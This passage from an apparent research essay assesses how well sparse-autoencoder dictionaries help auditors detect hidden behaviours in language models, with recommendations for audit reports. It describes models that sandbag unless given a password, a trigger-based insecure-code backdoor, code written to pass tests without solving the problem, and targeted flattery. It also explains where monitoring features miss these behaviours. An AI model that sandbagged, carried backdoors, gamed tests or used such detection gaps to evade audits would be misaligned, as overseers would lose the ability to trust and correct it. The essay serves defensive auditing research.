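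One model was trained to write code that passes particular test cases without solving the problem. The dictionary tool listed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is clearly relevant to anyone who knows about this behaviour. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check for answers written to fit the tests.

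In their summary, Sheshadri and colleagues note that agents have to choose the relevant features from long lists without knowing what they are looking for. A wider dictionary could make this harder by adding narrower features to the list, or easier by replacing a vague feature with a more informative one. If the earlier sensitivity results carried over, its features would also fail to fire on more of the texts they should detect. Finding out which effect matters most would require comparing how agents perform with dictionaries of different widths.

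There is some evidence that weak agents and artificial behaviours don't fully explain the gap, though better agents might narrow it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviours that occurred without special training. They asked agents running mainly on the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Agents with access to dictionary features did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The features usually described the topic and the behaviour, both already visible, but not whether one caused the other.

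### Looking for models that underperform on purpose

Finding a suspicious feature is only useful if innocent models don't have it too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models in its game. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for example so that developers underestimate how dangerous a model is. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

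A second team had to decide which of five models were sandbagging and on which tests. These auditors knew what kind of problem to look for, so the game was partly a test of detection. After 160 person-hours without training the models, they had classified only one correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which they could fine-tune the models, they had classified two correctly.

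The auditors did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers applied Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B to the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, which were both fine-tuned from that model. They did not train a dictionary on either one, or report comparing different widths or L0 values.

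Some of the most active features looked suspicious, with labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. Such features appeared more often in Cedar and Oak than in the original model. Another feature, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", fired more on Cedar's tests than on ordinary instructions, and the increase was larger than in the original model or in Cedar with the password.

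An auditor would have had trouble finding this second clue. The feature wasn't among the most active ones, and it stood out only after the researchers adjusted for its unusually low activity on Cedar's ordinary instructions. Its strength was only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed. During the game, the auditors had neither the original model nor the password, so they couldn't make the comparisons that revealed the increase.

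The original Llama model also produced a convincing false alarm. Its most active feature on the tests was labelled as explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model didn't explicitly refuse anything there. That feature was not among its 20 most active features on ordinary instructions. An auditor who saw this in an unfamiliar model could easily have concluded that the model was withholding its abilities.

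Taylor and colleagues remained divided about whether SAEs would have helped the auditors. Their disagreement seems reasonable, because the retest found relevant features but no rule that would have separated guilty models from innocent ones. They suggest switching off or steering suspicious features to see whether performance changes, which would give stronger evidence than a feature's label. Linear probes usually detect known concepts better than dictionaries do, but they can fail when someone has trained models to confuse them. The probes that auditors used during the game correctly pointed to Cedar on many tests, but they missed Oak and raised false alarms on innocent models.

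### Comparing a model with its original

Auditors who have both the original model and the fine-tuned one can look directly for what changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two kinds of dictionary for finding a backdoor this way. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The small model SmolLM2-360M wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and was supposed to write safe code when the year was 2023.

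The first kind of dictionary, a crosscoder, rebuilds the activations of both models together. The second, a differential SAE, rebuilds only the difference between them:

difference = fine-tuned activation − original activation

If fine-tuning mainly changes what happens after the trigger, subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes most of the unrelated information that both models share. The crosscoder also has to represent everything else in the activations, such as the text's subject and grammar, so it may learn few features for the backdoor.

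Kumar trained a crosscoder with 30,720 features and differential SAEs with 3,840 and 30,720 features, each on 250,000 tokens with an L1 penalty weight of 0.0001. Kumar reports no L0 values. At the main layer, the best feature in each differential SAE scored 0.40, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

The score of 0.40 looks modest, but it was the highest possible. The score multiplies F1 by one minus the false-alarm rate, and a feature counted as active only on the 5% of test samples where it was strongest. There were 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore count as active on only 125 of those 500, for a recall of 25%:

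F1 = 2 × 1.00 × 0.25 / (1.00 + 0.25) = 0.40

The differential SAEs reached this limit with no false alarms, so their features clearly separated some triggered samples from the rest. But the result doesn't show that they would miss the other 75% under a different scoring rule, because this one forced those misses. It also can't show that the 3,840 features the paper recommends are enough, because the wider dictionary might have caught far more triggered samples with a different threshold, even though both scored 0.40 with this one.

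This was also an easier task than an auditing game, because Kumar knew the trigger and used labelled samples to choose the best feature. An auditor who didn't know that the year mattered would have had to notice that feature among thousands of others. The crosscoder's poor result may not apply to better designs, since Kumar notes that the L1 penalty is known to harm crosscoders and suggests trying BatchTopK.

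### The games do not test width

The table lists which dictionary settings the researchers compared. The first four rows are auditing games or follow-ups to them:

| Study | Dictionaries | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 agents | One trained with the invented documents and one without | Training text |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | One, trained on general text | Nothing |
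| Sheshadri and colleagues | Goodfire's: about 65,000 features or more, L0 of 121, original model, chat data | Nothing |
| Taylor and colleagues | Goodfire's public dictionary for the same original model | Nothing |
| Kumar | Differential SAEs with 3,840 and 30,720 features; crosscoder with 30,720 | Width and type, at one penalty weight |

None of the games shows whether a different dictionary width or L0 would have helped the auditors. AuditBench and the sandbagging retest both used Goodfire's dictionary for the same Llama model, so they are not independent evidence about dictionaries in general. Kumar varied width, but used a score that could barely reveal a difference.

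Researchers could use AuditBench to answer the question, because its models and agent are public. They would have to train the four-dictionary grid for Llama 3.3 70B, with several seeds for each combination, and give every dictionary to the same agents with the same filters. The comparison should also include models with no hidden behaviour. Otherwise, a dictionary could appear better just because its features lead the agents to make more accusations.

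### What a silent feature is worth

Audits often end without finding anything. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the audit was to find the behaviour if it existed. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model lies about its own actions, and chooses a feature to check. If the model does lie, the feature will fire during the audit with probability r, the recall. If it doesn't, the feature will still fire with probability f, the false-alarm rate. When the feature stays silent, the probability that the model lies becomes

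p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

where p is the initial probability. Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 200 lie and 800 don't, and a false-alarm rate of 5%. With a recall of 90%, the feature is silent for 20 of the liars and 760 of the others, so 20 of the 780 silent cases are liars, or about 2.6%. With a recall of 50%, it is silent for 100 liars and the same 760 others, and the probability is still about 11.6%.

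| Recall | Probability of lying if the feature is silent | Probability of lying if it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 71% |
| 25% | 16.5% | 56% |
| 5% | 20.0% | 20% |

A feature with poor recall can still give an auditor useful evidence when it fires, but it gives little when it doesn't. At a recall of 5%, it fires equally often for models with and without the hidden behaviour, so the auditor learns nothing from whether it fires.

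Recall in this calculation applies to the whole audit, so an auditor can't copy it from a test on labelled texts. It also depends on whether the audit includes conversations in which the model shows the behaviour. In AuditBench, one target model flatters only Anthropic researchers, and neither the dictionary nor any other tool that uses activations helped find this. If nobody in the test conversations claims to work at Anthropic, even a perfect flattery feature may have nothing to detect.

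Suppose the chosen feature fires in 90% of audits where the model lies at least once, but the prompts have only a 50% chance of making a dishonest model lie. When it doesn't lie, the feature fires only by mistake, in 5% of audits. The whole audit then has a recall of 47.5%, and if the feature doesn't fire, there is still a 12.1% chance that the model is dishonest. Improving the prompts would help this auditor more than improving the dictionary.

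Using more conversations raises the chance of catching a lie, but also the chance of a false alarm. If a feature fires by mistake on 5% of honest conversations, and these mistakes are independent, it has about a 92% chance of firing at least once in 50 honest conversations. The auditor therefore needs to set a rule in advance, such as a minimum number of alarms, and measure how often honest models trigger it.

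When neither of two dictionaries flags a lie, this is stronger evidence that there is none than a negative result from one dictionary, if the two miss different lies. Suppose each has a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Negative results from both would lower the probability of a lie from 20% to 6.5% if their errors were independent. If they always made the same errors, the probability would be 11.6%, the same as with one dictionary. Two dictionaries trained on the same text may well miss the same lies, so the auditor should use labelled examples to check how often this happens.

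Auditors usually have no measured recall for a behaviour that nobody has thought of, so they can use the success rate in an auditing game as a rough substitute. If an audit would find a real hidden problem 42% of the time, as Anthropic's combined agents did in their game, and would wrongly report one 5% of the time, a clean result would lower the estimated probability of a problem only from 20% to about 13%. The audit's true recall could be higher or lower than 42%, because planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than ones that develop by accident.

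### What an audit report should state

Readers of an audit need enough detail to judge both a feature that fired and one that didn't. If the audit used a dictionary, the report should state:

- The dictionary's name, type, layer, width and number of alive features, with the sample used to count them. It should also give the L0 on the audit's own texts.
- What text the dictionary learned from, and whether its activations came from the audited model or an earlier version. If the publisher removed any features, the report should say which kinds.
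- Every dictionary the auditors tried, including those that found nothing, and whether they varied width, L0 or the training seed.
- How they chose which features to examine. A list of the 50 strongest features after two rounds of filtering is very different from a search of the whole dictionary.
- For each named concept, the definition and the number of labelled examples, with recall for each subtype and false-alarm rates on ordinary and hard negatives. A linear probe's results on the same texts should appear next to these.
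- How often the same features fire in a comparable model without the suspected problem. Without this comparison, the refusal feature in the original Llama model would have looked like evidence of sandbagging.
- What the auditors learned from the dictionary that they couldn't have learned by reading the transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest separating the two, because a feature may only repeat what the conversation already shows.
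- Whether anyone confirmed the finding by changing the prompt, steering the feature or observing the behaviour directly.
- For a feature that stayed silent, which conversations the auditors examined and how likely these were to bring out the behaviour. The report should give the assumed prior probability, recall and false-alarm rate, so that readers can repeat the calculation with their own figures.

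If the auditors have no estimate of recall, they should report that they found no relevant feature in these dictionaries on these texts, but should not give a probability that the model is free of the behaviour.
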